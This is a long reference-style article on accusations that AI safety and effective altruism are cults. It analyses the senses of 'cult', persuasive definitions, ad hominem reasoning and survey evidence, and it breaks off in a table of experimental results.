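# The charge that AI safety is a cult, and its use in policy debates

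## The parties to the dispute and what they mean by "cult"

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. Many people in the field think future AI systems could wipe out humanity, and their opponents often call them a cult. These opponents include investors and government officials who oppose regulation, scholars who want much tighter regulation of the AI industry, and some former members of the movement. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo circulated in the White House in September 2026 portrayed effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds a good deal of AI safety work, as fringe and cultish.

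### The parties and what they want from the law

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits of advanced models, and a federal law that leaves states free to pass stricter ones. Some signatories, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, work mainly on catastrophic risk, but others, such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, do not. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

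Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Most of its members trace it to a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that people have the same duty to strangers in a distant famine (Levov, 2026, *Getting Good*). The organised movement dates from 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Some members then extended the argument to people not yet born. If trillions of people could live in the future, preventing a catastrophe that would rule out their lives may matter more than anything else a donor can do. That makes existential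 risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects) a natural cause for the movement, and AI is the most prominent example. EA also funds work on poverty and animal welfare, and it has no legislative programme of its own. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a critic, says its standard position on AI is to slow development down and solve the technical safety problem first (2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*).

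The rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They began with an interest in errors in reasoning, and they worked out many of the arguments about AI risk years before companies or governments took notice. They share members and donors with effective altruism, though plenty of people belong to only one. They have no common legislative programme, but Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute belongs to what Goertzel calls the harder-line wing, which wants AI development to stop indefinitely. Most of the lurid material in cult charges concerns this community. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses it of fostering salvation stories and abusive experiments, and argues that this history matters now that its alumni are asking for public trust.

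Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Their best-known label is "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. Their best-known ally is the investor Marc Andreessen, who described belief in AI risk as an apocalypse cult in a 2023 essay. Accelerationists want few or no laws aimed at AI, and many favour preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws on AI. The Trump administration has often wanted similar policies. Forlini attributes the administration's resistance to regulation to fears that the US would lose ground to China and that a slowdown would sink the stock market. These motives differ from a belief in acceleration for its own sake.

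AI ethics critics are scholars and campaigners who put the present harms of AI first and distrust both the industry and talk of extinction. The essayist Ruby Thelot gives typical examples in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026): facial recognition that misidentifies Black and brown faces, policing software that deepens cycles of imprisonment, and hiring software that shuts out disabled applicants. These critics want laws regulating such uses. Several of them also use the word "cult". Nathalie Maréchal writes of a "cult of AI", and the philosopher Émile Torres calls effective altruism a dangerous cult in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). An accelerationist and an AI ethics critic can therefore make the same accusation but want opposite laws.

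### Four senses of the word

In everyday speech "cult" is an insult. The religion scholar Rebecca Moore, in *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (2018), an essay for the site Erraticus, observed that people use the word for religions they disapprove of, but not for Baptists or Catholics. In 2021 two other scholars of religion gathered over 2,000 responses to questions about the term. *'Cult' rhetoric in the twenty-first century* (Thomas and Graham-Hyde, 2024) reports that respondents commonly used "cult" and viewed it negatively. They were less likely to use "new religious movement" and more likely to see it as neutral. One respondent defined a cult as "a dangerously devoted group of religious people". But many associated the word with politics, health, education or the media, so it is not unusual to apply it to a movement with no god or scripture.

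Sociologists once used "cult" for something almost opposite to the popular image. Colin Campbell describes the history of this usage in the entry *Cult* in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*. The German theologian Ernst Troeltsch had distinguished the church, the sect, and mysticism, which was so individual that it hardly produced organisations. In 1932 the sociologist Howard Becker gave the name "cult" to the small, often short-lived groups that mysticism did produce. These groups had little structure, and their members held private beliefs. Later sociologists kept two features, beliefs that depart from some orthodoxy and a very loose organisation. According to another entry in the same encyclopedia, Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge described "audience cults", which have virtually no organisation because their consumers make no significant commitment. A cult in this sense may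 have no leader to obey and nothing to escape from. By the 1990s the negative popular meaning had displaced the technical one, a change Richardson (1993) traced in *Definitions of Cult*.

Scholars of religion had by then largely adopted the term "new religious movement" so that they could study such groups without insulting them. But "new" can be misleading. Moore points out that the Hare Krishnas, for example, were new to the United States in the 1960s but came from an old Indian tradition. Some writers on cults now use "new religious movement" for harmless groups and "cult" for harmful ones, which makes the choice of term a judgment again. Applying the term "new religious movement" to AI safety also assumes that AI safety is a religion.

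In the last sense, a cult is a high-control group, one that closely governs its members' information, relationships and behaviour. The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), whose work includes research on psychological abuse, finds three things common to most definitions of a cult: a controlling and demanding leader, high levels of exploitative manipulation as reported by former members and outsiders, and reports of abuse from a large share of those who left. It adds that each is a matter of degree. This sense has the advantage that someone could check whether a group fits it, and it doesn't depend on whether the group's beliefs are odd. Thomas and Graham-Hyde, who once argued that scholars should avoid the word "cult", now accept that the word helps survivors of abuse name what happened to them.

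A critic who replaces "cult" with "high-control group" still has to say who controls whom, and how. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, examined the related phrase "high demand group". Dean Kelley had introduced "high demand movements" as a category for sorting data in a 1972 book on why conservative churches were growing. By 1979, anti-cult campaigners were using the phrase as a more persuasive substitute for "cult". Laycock concludes that the two terms now mean the same thing, and that the newer one hides the prejudice behind an air of expertise.

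### Describing and condemning at once

Calling a group a cult both describes it and passes judgement on it. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson argued that words of this kind have a descriptive meaning, which determines what they apply to, and an emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval they express. A speaker can exploit this with what Stevenson called a persuasive definition, which changes the descriptive meaning, usually by making a vague word more precise, but keeps the emotive meaning. The same approval or disapproval then applies to whatever fits the new description.

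CNRS's *Persuasive Definition* sets out Stevenson's own example, in which two people discuss a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he has little education and makes few literary references. The other answers that he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a deeper culture than many people with better schooling. The second speaker has redefined "culture" to fit the friend, who gains the prestige of the old meaning.

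A speaker who wants to discredit a group can exploit the hostile feeling attached to the word "cult". The speaker defines the word mildly, as a close community with an unusual belief and an admired founder, and shows, perhaps correctly, that the group has all of these. The audience hears "cult" and thinks of Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 people died in 1978. The group is then severely condemned, although nobody has offered any evidence of captivity, fraud or abuse.

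Official definitions can encourage the same shift in meaning. In 2025 an inquiry by the parliament of Victoria, in Australia, used a definition by Louis Jolyon West and Michael Langone. It begins with a group that shows "great or excessive devotion" to a person, idea or thing, which also describes political parties. The rest of the definition requires unethical manipulation that harms people, a much more serious charge. A critic can show that a group is devoted, call it a cult, and leave the audience to assume the manipulation. Thompson and Doherty (2025), who study religion and law, told the inquiry that its language about cults was "empirically invalid".

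A speaker can redefine a loaded word fairly. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, proposes that the speaker must make the new sense plain and give a reason for attaching it to this word instead of a new one. One of Aberdein's examples is a saying attributed to Gandhi, that a victory is one after which the defeated does not hate the victor. Listeners can see at once that this departs from ordinary usage, and they can guess at the argument behind it. A critic of AI safety could pass the test by writing "by a cult I mean a group whose leaders cut members off from their families, and here is the testimony", which gives readers a claim and evidence to examine. A writer who uses the word in a headline and never defines it fails the test. Torres has at least tried to meet it, in a long essay of December 2025 on how effective altruism fits the term.

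Defenders of AI safety are open to the same complaint. The CNRS entry criticizes Stevenson for treating only the second speaker as a persuader, when the first has also chosen a definition, the traditional one, which excludes the friend. Someone who replies that a real cult needs a walled compound and a living messiah has likewise chosen a definition for its result. An argument over whether AI safety is "really" a cult is therefore unlikely to settle anything. In a post for the London School of Economics, Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) recommend asking what the speaker means by the word, and list possible meanings, including a high-control environment, strange beliefs, duplicitous leadership and undesirable political views. These require different evidence, and a group can easily have one of them without the others.

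Speakers can also keep a word's descriptive meaning and change the feeling it carries, which Stevenson called a quasi-definition. The investor Peter Thiel comes close to this in *Zero to One* (2014), where he praises the best startups as slightly less extreme kinds of cults. He says cults are "fanatically wrong" about something important, while good startups are "fanatically right" about something outsiders have missed. On this view both are zealous, and whether to condemn a group depends entirely on whether it is mistaken. The parties disagree about whether the AI safety group is mistaken, and observations about its zeal can't settle that.

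### Doomers, believers, conformists and plotters

Critics often make the cult charge together with others that sound similar and assert something else.

"Doomer", the simplest of these terms, is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. It concerns only what a person believes, so a doomer need not belong to any group. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development, as Curi and Caputo note. The three are business rivals, so they are unlikely to have come to that view by submitting to a common leader.

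Calling AI safety a "secular religion" is a claim about the structure of its beliefs. Thelot finds six stages in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a perfected world. Stories about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, follow the same stages, with the engineer who makes the machine safe as the saviour. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. This inference is weak. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid on course for Earth would fit the six stages too, and nobody would advise a government to ignore it for that reason. Thelot's list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world is a better argument. It gives some reason to start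 out sceptical of the next prediction, though most of the failed ones rested on scripture and the AI warnings rest on arguments that people can inspect. A religion is also not a cult in the high-control sense, since most believers lead ordinary lives outside worship.

Groupthink also occurs in respectable institutions. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in 1972 for the way a close-knit group of decision-makers, such as a president's advisers, can value agreement so highly that its members stop voicing doubts. A critic who suspects AI safety of groupthink is claiming that its members have too little contact with people who disagree, and the remedy is outside review. This is a much smaller claim than the cult charge, and probably a more useful one to investigate, because it can be true even if the members are sincere and no one has manipulated them.

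Some critics allege a paid plot instead. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Musk called the affair a "psy op". Parker Thayer, a researcher, thought Coxon's posts were the start of a well-funded publicity operation for Democrats who wanted to regulate AI. Thayer pointed out that the accounts that first spread the posts belonged to people in funding networks tied to Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two investors in Anthropic. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports these claims and a commercial version of the theory, in which leading AI companies stir up fear so that costly rules will keep smaller rivals out.

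The charge that AI safety is a cult conflicts with the charge that it is a paid plot. Cult members have been deceived into believing what they say, whereas people in a paid plot say things they don't believe, or don't care about, for money. The same fact can therefore support one accusation and undermine the other. According to press accounts of Coxon's resignation, he left two months before his shares in the company vested. A hired agent would be unlikely to give up that money, but a devotee might do so gladly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote at the time that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" If Hubinger meant it, his statement weakens the plot charge but not the cult charge. A critic who uses both accusations can explain away any fact in the movement's favour.

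Some critics have tried to combine the two. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt but says that an organised network stage-managed the resignation. Both can be true, but that leaves much less of a plot, since sincere people often plan publicity, as trade unions and churches do. The remaining complaint is about disclosure. On Goertzel's account, Coxon moved in effective altruist circles before he joined an AI company, and let the public think his work had changed his mind. Reporters can check that claim. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) makes one that is harder to check. According to Gyges, a core group hides its role, and everyone else in AI safety is "in effect, a smokescreen" for it. On that theory, every sober researcher with no link to the core helps conceal it, so it is difficult to say what evidence Gyges would accept against the theory.

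Events in October 2026 came closer to testing the commercial theory. That month *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. AI safety advocates widely criticised it, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than a rival bill and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft supports the suspicion that an AI company will try to shape the law to suit itself, but the advocates' criticism counts against the view that they speak for the company.

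### The same word for those who fear AI and those who build it

Anthropic is a hard case for every definition, because its leaders both warn about AI and sell it. The White House memo placed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the founders of effective altruism and blamed the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline". Amodei says he is not a member of the movement. Two months later the journalist Matthew d'Ancona attacked the company from the other side in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026). He argues that its founders are so sure of their own virtue that they are racing ahead with a technology that could kill everyone, and that their presumption has led them to "cult-like and even explicitly religious places". Torres also treats the company as basically part of effective altruism and thinks the movement does great harm.

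The everyday sense of "cult" covers all of these uses, but it conveys only the speaker's disapproval. Becker's sense fits badly, since a company with 5,300 employees and a stock market listing is neither loose nor short-lived. To apply "new religious movement", someone would have to show that the company or its critics practise a religion. Only the high-control sense means the same thing whichever side it is applied to. An investigator could ask how a company or a campaign group treats people who dissent or leave, and the answer would not depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

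It would not show the investigator whether AI is dangerous, either. The memo's author used the idea of a cult to make warnings about AI look foolish. D'Ancona also used the idea, but accepted that the danger is real and accused Anthropic of adding to it. Others worry that some effective altruists have grown too close to the companies they hope to restrain. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) describes this problem in terms of ties to the industry and an openness to handing the future to AI, and readers can examine both claims without first deciding what a cult is.

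## How a cult charge works as an argument

A group could be a cult and still be right about AI, or be entirely healthy and wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson kept the two matters apart in *Book Review*, on Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists, *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Chivers wanted to know whether the rationalists were "just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult", and also whether there was some real chance that they were right. A critic who wants to move from "cult" to "wrong" needs an argument, which usually has three premises:

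1. AI safety has the marks of a cult.
2. Cults form their beliefs by social pressure and not by evidence.
3. AI safety asserts that AI may be catastrophic.

If all three are true, they suggest that people in AI safety expect a catastrophe because the people around them do, regardless of the evidence. Critics draw one or more of four conclusions from this: that the claim about catastrophe is false, that it needs no answer, that the word of the people making it deserves less weight, or that those people should not shape the law. Critics seldom say which conclusion they mean, and each needs quite different support.

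### The premises

Social pressure plausibly explains what members of a high-control group believe, because a group that cuts its members off from outsiders also cuts them off from objections. It is a much worse explanation when the group's beliefs are merely odd. A critic who infers social pressure from odd beliefs has switched from one sense of "cult" to another. Andreessen comes close to this in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His main evidence that "AI risk" has become a cult is that beliefs about AI match an encyclopedia's description of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming transformation of society. That match can't show how people came to hold those beliefs. He also links to an account of life around two rationalist organisations, which is better evidence for his charge, but he doesn't discuss it.

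The premise about social pressure also has exceptions. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), the philosopher Douglas Walton separates three kinds of generalisation. A single counter-example refutes a universal generalisation, such as a statement about all triangles. A statistical one gives a proportion. A defeasible one, such as "birds fly", holds in normal cases but can fail in special ones, such as when the bird is a penguin. "Cults form their beliefs by social pressure" is defeasible. If a cult member publishes a mathematical proof, anyone can check whether it is correct, regardless of any social pressure on the member.

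People in AI safety say AI may be catastrophic, but so do others. The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter, pointed to a letter on the risk of human extinction signed by the leaders of most of the major AI companies. A critic could reply that these leaders got the fear from the movement. That may be partly true, but being convinced by an argument isn't social pressure. The critic would need separate evidence about how the fear spread.

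### From the group to the claim

Suppose the critic is right, and people in AI safety would predict a catastrophe whatever the evidence. Their prediction is then worthless as evidence, but that doesn't make it false. By Bayes' theorem, a listener who hears a group assert something should multiply the earlier odds that it is true by this ratio:

P(the group asserts it, if it is true) / P(the group asserts it, if it is false)

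If a group would predict catastrophe whether or not one was coming, its prediction is equally likely in both cases, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A listener who had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% should leave it there. To lower that figure, the critic would have to show that the group is more likely to predict catastrophe when none is coming, and social pressure gives no reason to expect that.

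The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from where it came from. An example is "The idea of killer AI comes from science fiction, so it won't happen." Andreessen traces the fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus and to *Frankenstein*, and a reader who took those origins as proof that AI is safe would commit the fallacy.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, described a closely related form of argument in the 1940s and named it "Bulverism" after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and explains how the opponent came to be wrong. Lewis's counter-example was a man who calculates that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone might suspect wishful thinking, but the only way to find out is to redo the sum. If the sum is wrong, the man's wishes may help to explain the error. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021),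 Venkatesh Rao attributes worry about superintelligence to clever people's inflated idea of how much cleverness matters, and calls it "anthropic narcissism". He may be right about their motives, but the worry could still be justified.

Lewis also noticed that anyone can argue this way. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* reported Andreessen's attack on the AI-risk movement as a cult, then described the backlash as becoming a "religion of the engineers". If a psychological explanation is enough to refute people who fear AI, another can refute people who want to build it faster, and neither helps settle whether AI is dangerous.

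People in AI safety have published their arguments, and an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Calling them a cult would be enough to dismiss their claim only if their word were the sole reason to take it seriously. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still objected that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer the question of whether it will. Jacobs goes too far when he adds that Andreessen only called people names. Andreessen also argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and he asked what evidence could ever refute the fear, and readers can judge both responses separately from the cult charge.

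A more modest version of this conclusion is that, since nobody has time to answer everything, a senator's staff may reasonably decline to spend an afternoon on a strange group's theory. But that decision about how to use their time doesn't refute the theory.

Giving the speakers' word less weight is the easiest of the four conclusions to defend. It requires that the group forms beliefs by social pressure and that the listener is relying on the group's word. Both conditions hold when a researcher says, in effect, "I have studied this for twenty years and I am terrified," but neither determines how much less weight the listener should give the claim. The author of *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is 95% sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious stories and that this should lower their credibility to some degree, but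 doesn't know by how much. The essay also points out that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would see only failed ones however reliable such predictions were. That weakens the inference from lists of failed prophecies, such as Thelot's.

Facts about how people form beliefs can't establish who should shape the law without a further premise about politics. Andreessen writes of cults that their "extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society". If he means that no private group should dictate the law, he is right, but that applies equally to investors and doesn't depend on anyone being in a cult. If he means that lawmakers should not listen to such people at all, the rule would exclude a great many citizens whose views on abortion or alcohol come from the church they grew up in.

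Krabbe and Walton discuss exclusions of this kind in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993). In 1986 Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, said she saw nothing moral in people with good salaries and inflation-proof pensions urging sanctions against South Africa, because black workers there would lose their jobs. The political theorist Steven Lukes objected that excluding people on such grounds would stop most people from taking a moral stand on many issues. A rule against advice from people with strange beliefs would have a similar effect.

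Andreessen has a better argument about the law, which doesn't depend on the cult charge. He compares sincere campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and companies that would profit from regulation to the bootleggers. Even when the Baptists are right, he says, the bootleggers use them as cover. That is a reason to check a bill for clauses that favour large companies, however well the campaigners have reasoned. Evidence of control would matter more for a public appointment, because an official whose leader decides what she may read cannot do the job independently. But the critic would need evidence about that official, not about the movement in general.

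### When attacking the person is fair

An ad hominem argument answers a claim by attacking the person who makes it. Textbooks usually describe two forms, abusive and circumstantial. The abusive form uses someone's bad character as a reason to reject their argument: "Yudkowsky is arrogant, so ignore what he says about AI." Walton prefers to call it "direct", because "abusive" suggests that it is always a fallacy. The circumstantial form relies on a conflict between what someone argues and what they do: "She says AI could kill everyone, but she works for a company that builds it."

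Many textbooks also use "circumstantial" for accusations of bias. Krabbe and Walton think this is confused, because someone who alleges bias is complaining that the speaker's interests fit the argument too well. Andreessen alleges bias when he says of AI safety experts that "They are paid to be doomers", and inconsistency when he says that people who fear AI go on building it. Salary records might support the first accusation, but the second requires showing that the person's work really conflicts with the warning.

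Guilt by association uses one person's bad character against another person's argument. Andreessen names Sam Bankman-Fried as a donor to the AI risk cult, seven months after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The collapse was a good reason to ask how organisations that took his money checked their donors, but it had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Poisoning the well means discrediting people in advance so that listeners discount whatever they say. John Henry Newman introduced the phrase in 1864, while answering an accusation that Catholic priests did not value truth for its own sake. Anyone who accepted that accusation would take his denial for another lie. In a debate over AI policy, someone could poison the well by telling a committee that the next witness belongs to a cult that trains its members to sound reasonable. Krabbe and Walton treat poisoning the well as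 an extreme accusation of bias. They consider it always a fallacy in a discussion meant to resolve a disagreement, because it leaves the other person no way to take part.

Walton does not treat personal attacks in general as fallacies. A lawyer may question a witness's honesty, because the jury depends on it. He gives three questions for judging a direct attack:

- How good is the evidence for the accusation?
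- Is character relevant to this kind of discussion?
- Is the attacker saying that everyone should reject the argument outright, or only that the person's word should count for less within the total body of evidence?

A speaker's honesty matters much more for a private recollection than for a published calculation about AI. If a former employee says that a company hid a dangerous test result, and nobody else saw it, the employee's honesty matters a great deal. It hardly matters if the employee publishes the result and other researchers can reproduce it.

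For the circumstantial form, Walton also asks whether the person can explain the inconsistency. He discusses a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child may fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, but the parent can answer that nicotine is addictive, which is a reason never to start. The researcher at the AI company might say that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Listeners may find that a poor excuse, but they have to consider it before they call her a hypocrite. Even if she is a hypocrite, that does not weaken her evidence about AI.

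A fair personal attack shifts the burden of proof to its target, who must be able to meet it. Krabbe and Walton give the example of Wilma, who argues that reports on acid rain exaggerate the problem but does not mention that she sits on the board of a coal company. Bob is right to point this out. Wilma can then concede that anyone would expect a coal director to hold her view, and cite an independent investigation that reached the same result. Bob then has to respond to the investigation.

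Walton calls the tactic "inherently dangerous and emotional" in *Personal attack in argumentation* (2012). Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, tested Walton's whole method by whether it helps people reach and share justified opinions, and concluded that many of his schemes are fallacious by that standard. The objection has some force here, because Walton's questions help to decide who should speak next in a dispute, but not how far a reader should lower their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe after learning that a researcher belongs to a strange group.

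### Judging the source when the argument is too hard

The best defence of the cult charge is that most people cannot assess a technical argument about superintelligence, and a clever enough speaker could persuade them of almost anything. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made this defence in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, on his site Idle Words. In his twenties he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and he would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade. The rationalist writer Scott Alexander had reached a similar conclusion about himself after reading crackpot histories that each convinced him but contradicted one another. He adopted a policy of distrusting his own sense of being convinced, which he called "epistemic learned helplessness".

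Cegłowski then imagines visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. On what he calls the inside view, the listener weighs their arguments and after an hour finds them irrefutable. On the outside view, the listener notices that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult. The outside view is sensible because the likelihood ratio used to weigh testimony applies here too. If the visitors were just as likely to persuade the listener whether or not a UFO was coming, the listener's conviction is no evidence of one.

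The story works because compounds and chanting would be worrying signs in any group, whatever it believed. Much of what Cegłowski then says against AI safety concerns its ideas instead: the enormous numbers of future people, the hope of immortality, and the resemblance of a superintelligent machine to God. He also says that his summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument is a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" the audience against it. Listeners who rely on judging the source of an argument have good reason to want a fair summary from him too.

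The outside view also depends on which comparison the listener chooses. People who warn about AI resemble prophets of the end of the world, who have a terrible record. Some also resemble engineers who warn about their own product, and most people would want to hear from those engineers. To find out which comparison is closer, the listener has to learn something about what the people giving the warnings know and how they came to know it.

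Cegłowski also offers inside arguments, and he gives them before the outside ones, as Lewis would have wanted. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing, and remarks that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. Those arguments need checking again after ten years of progress in AI. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* still recommended the talk, including its remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". That remark is hard to defend now that researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A listener who relied only on the outside arguments would have had no reason to notice the change.

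The defence supports caution, but not the conclusion that the group's argument is wrong. Someone who cannot follow an argument may reasonably withhold belief and ask people outside the group who can follow it, though deciding which experts to trust is also difficult.

### When every reply confirms the charge

Cegłowski adds that his robed visitors will have a brilliant argument for ignoring one's instincts about them, "but that's the inside view talking". This is sound advice for someone answering the door, but as a rule for public debate it means that listeners should become more suspicious as the reply gets better.

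Andreessen's essay has a similar problem. If people warn about AI while building it, he says to "watch their actions, not their words", and suggests that they want credit for important work. If they are paid to study the danger, he calls them bootleggers. If they are sincere and frightened, he says they have "whipped themselves into a frenzy". It is hard to see how believing in the danger could count in anyone's favour. Krabbe and Walton call this kind of trap the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out when discussing Wilma's case. If she plays down acid rain, she is called biased, and if she says it is serious, she is called a hypocrite for working with a coal company. Krabbe and Walton would allow the attack only if some reply to it could succeed.

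The trap is at its tightest when a critic treats both denial and calm as signs of membership. Cultists always deny it, the critic says, and if they stay calm, that shows how well the group has trained them. Probability theory rules this out. Let H be the hypothesis that a group is a cult and E an angry denial. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H, given E) + P(not E) × P(H, given not E)

The probability of H before anyone responds is an average of its probabilities after the possible responses. Suppose a reporter puts H at 30%, thinks an angry denial and a calm reply are equally likely, and would raise the probability to 40% after an angry denial. The reporter must then lower it to 20% after a calm reply. A reporter who would raise it in both cases should have started higher, and has learned nothing from the response.

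A denial doesn't clear the group, though, because members of real high-control groups deny the charge too. The reporter needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the accused respond, such as records or testimony from former members. It is also fair to ask the critic to describe, in advance, someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity and is not in a cult, because a critic who can't is using "cult" to mean the belief itself.

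People in AI safety can make the same mistake by dismissing critics because of their supposed motives. They may say that an investor attacks them to protect his portfolio, an ethics scholar because she wants their funding, and a former member out of spite. Any of these may be true in a given case, but someone who explains away every critic like this will dismiss valid criticism too. The Intrinsic Perspective called sceptics such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng "AI risk deniers", a label that makes disagreement sound like a personal failing, much as "cult" does. Defenders make a related error if they treat the failure of a bad cult charge as support for their warnings, since the warnings could still be false for other reasons.

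*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student's essay, received a polite reply on the forum, which is some evidence that the movement does not dismiss every critic. A reader who largely accepts the arguments for AI risk praised the essay's research, disagreed with its conclusion and asked its author a question about climate science. But the essay threatens nobody, so the reply doesn't show how the movement treats critics who accuse its leaders or depend on its money. Evidence that members shunned such critics would make the premise about social pressure much more credible, because members would then be penalized for listening to objections.

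## What the label does to an audience: experiments and polls

Psychologists and sociologists have run experiments and surveys on the word "cult", personal attacks and the label "conspiracy theory". None of the studies below concerned AI, but together they suggest that a cult charge does more damage to the people it describes than to their claims.

### The word "cult"

The psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer suspected that people who condemn a cult's methods are reacting to the label rather than the methods. For *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992), he had participants read the same description of a young man's indoctrination into a group, but varied which group he had joined. Burmeister's thesis *The representation of cults/new religious movements in the media* (2020) seems to describe this experiment but credits it to another researcher, Paul Olson. According to the thesis, the participants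 were 98 undergraduates, and most saw brainwashing in the smaller religious group but not in the Catholic one. Three quarters had a negative view of new religious movements, and 91.7% based their impressions on the media.

If the same thing happens with AI safety, readers who meet the word "cult" first may see manipulation in long hours, shared housing and intense loyalty that they might call dedication in a medical school. But a group's name also reminds readers of what they already know about it, so some of the difference may come from information rather than prejudice. The students were also judging how a group treats recruits, so their answers don't show whether they would believe its members on another subject.

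Olson compared the terms themselves, using a 2003 survey of 2,426 people in Nebraska. According to Burmeister, most said they would be "very uncomfortable" if a neighbour joined a cult, "somewhat comfortable" if the neighbour joined a new religious movement, and "very comfortable" with a new Christian church. Olson concluded that changing the term makes a very large difference even when people know nothing else about the group. This is good evidence that people hear the word "cult" as a condemnation, but weaker evidence that it misleads them, because many use it to mean a dangerous group and sensibly would not want one next door. The survey also measured comfort with a neighbour, which is more relevant to whether such people should have influence than to whether they are right.

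Dislike of cultists is also unusually widespread. *Whom Do People Dislike More* (Cragun, Henry and colleagues, 2012) used four surveys of three populations to compare attitudes to atheists, who are unpopular in the United States, with attitudes to people labelled as cultists. Respondents viewed the cultists even more negatively. Several characteristics of the respondents predicted their attitudes to atheists, but none predicted their attitudes to cultists, whom all kinds of respondents disliked. This makes "cult" a useful word for a political campaign. "Woke" offends some voters and flatters others, but "cult" should repel nearly everyone who accepts that it fits.

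An audience may not need much proof that the label fits. In *Perceptual Biases and Mock Juror Decision Making* (1999), Pfeifer gave people the transcript of a trial for child abuse or homicide. Some read that the defendant admitted belonging to a satanic cult, some that he allegedly belonged to one, and some read nothing about a cult. Mentioning the cult significantly affected ratings of guilt, even when it was only an allegation. The experiment is an extreme case, since "satanic" is itself a frightening word and jurors might think membership of such a group bears on whether someone committed a murder.

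### Attacks on scientists and on their evidence

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues measured what people believe after an attack on the person making a claim. They tested 439 college students and then 199 American adults. Each participant read 24 short scientific claims, 12 of which were included only to disguise the study's purpose. The other 12 each came from a named scientist and concerned invented or obscure phenomena, so that nobody would start with a firm opinion. In one, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

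A sentence of criticism followed six of the twelve claims, for example that Martinez had used no control group or that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and the researchers compared the ratings of criticised claims with the average for the same claims without criticism.

| Criticism added to the claim | Fall in support, students (points) | Fall in support, adults (points) |
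|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw in its design | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
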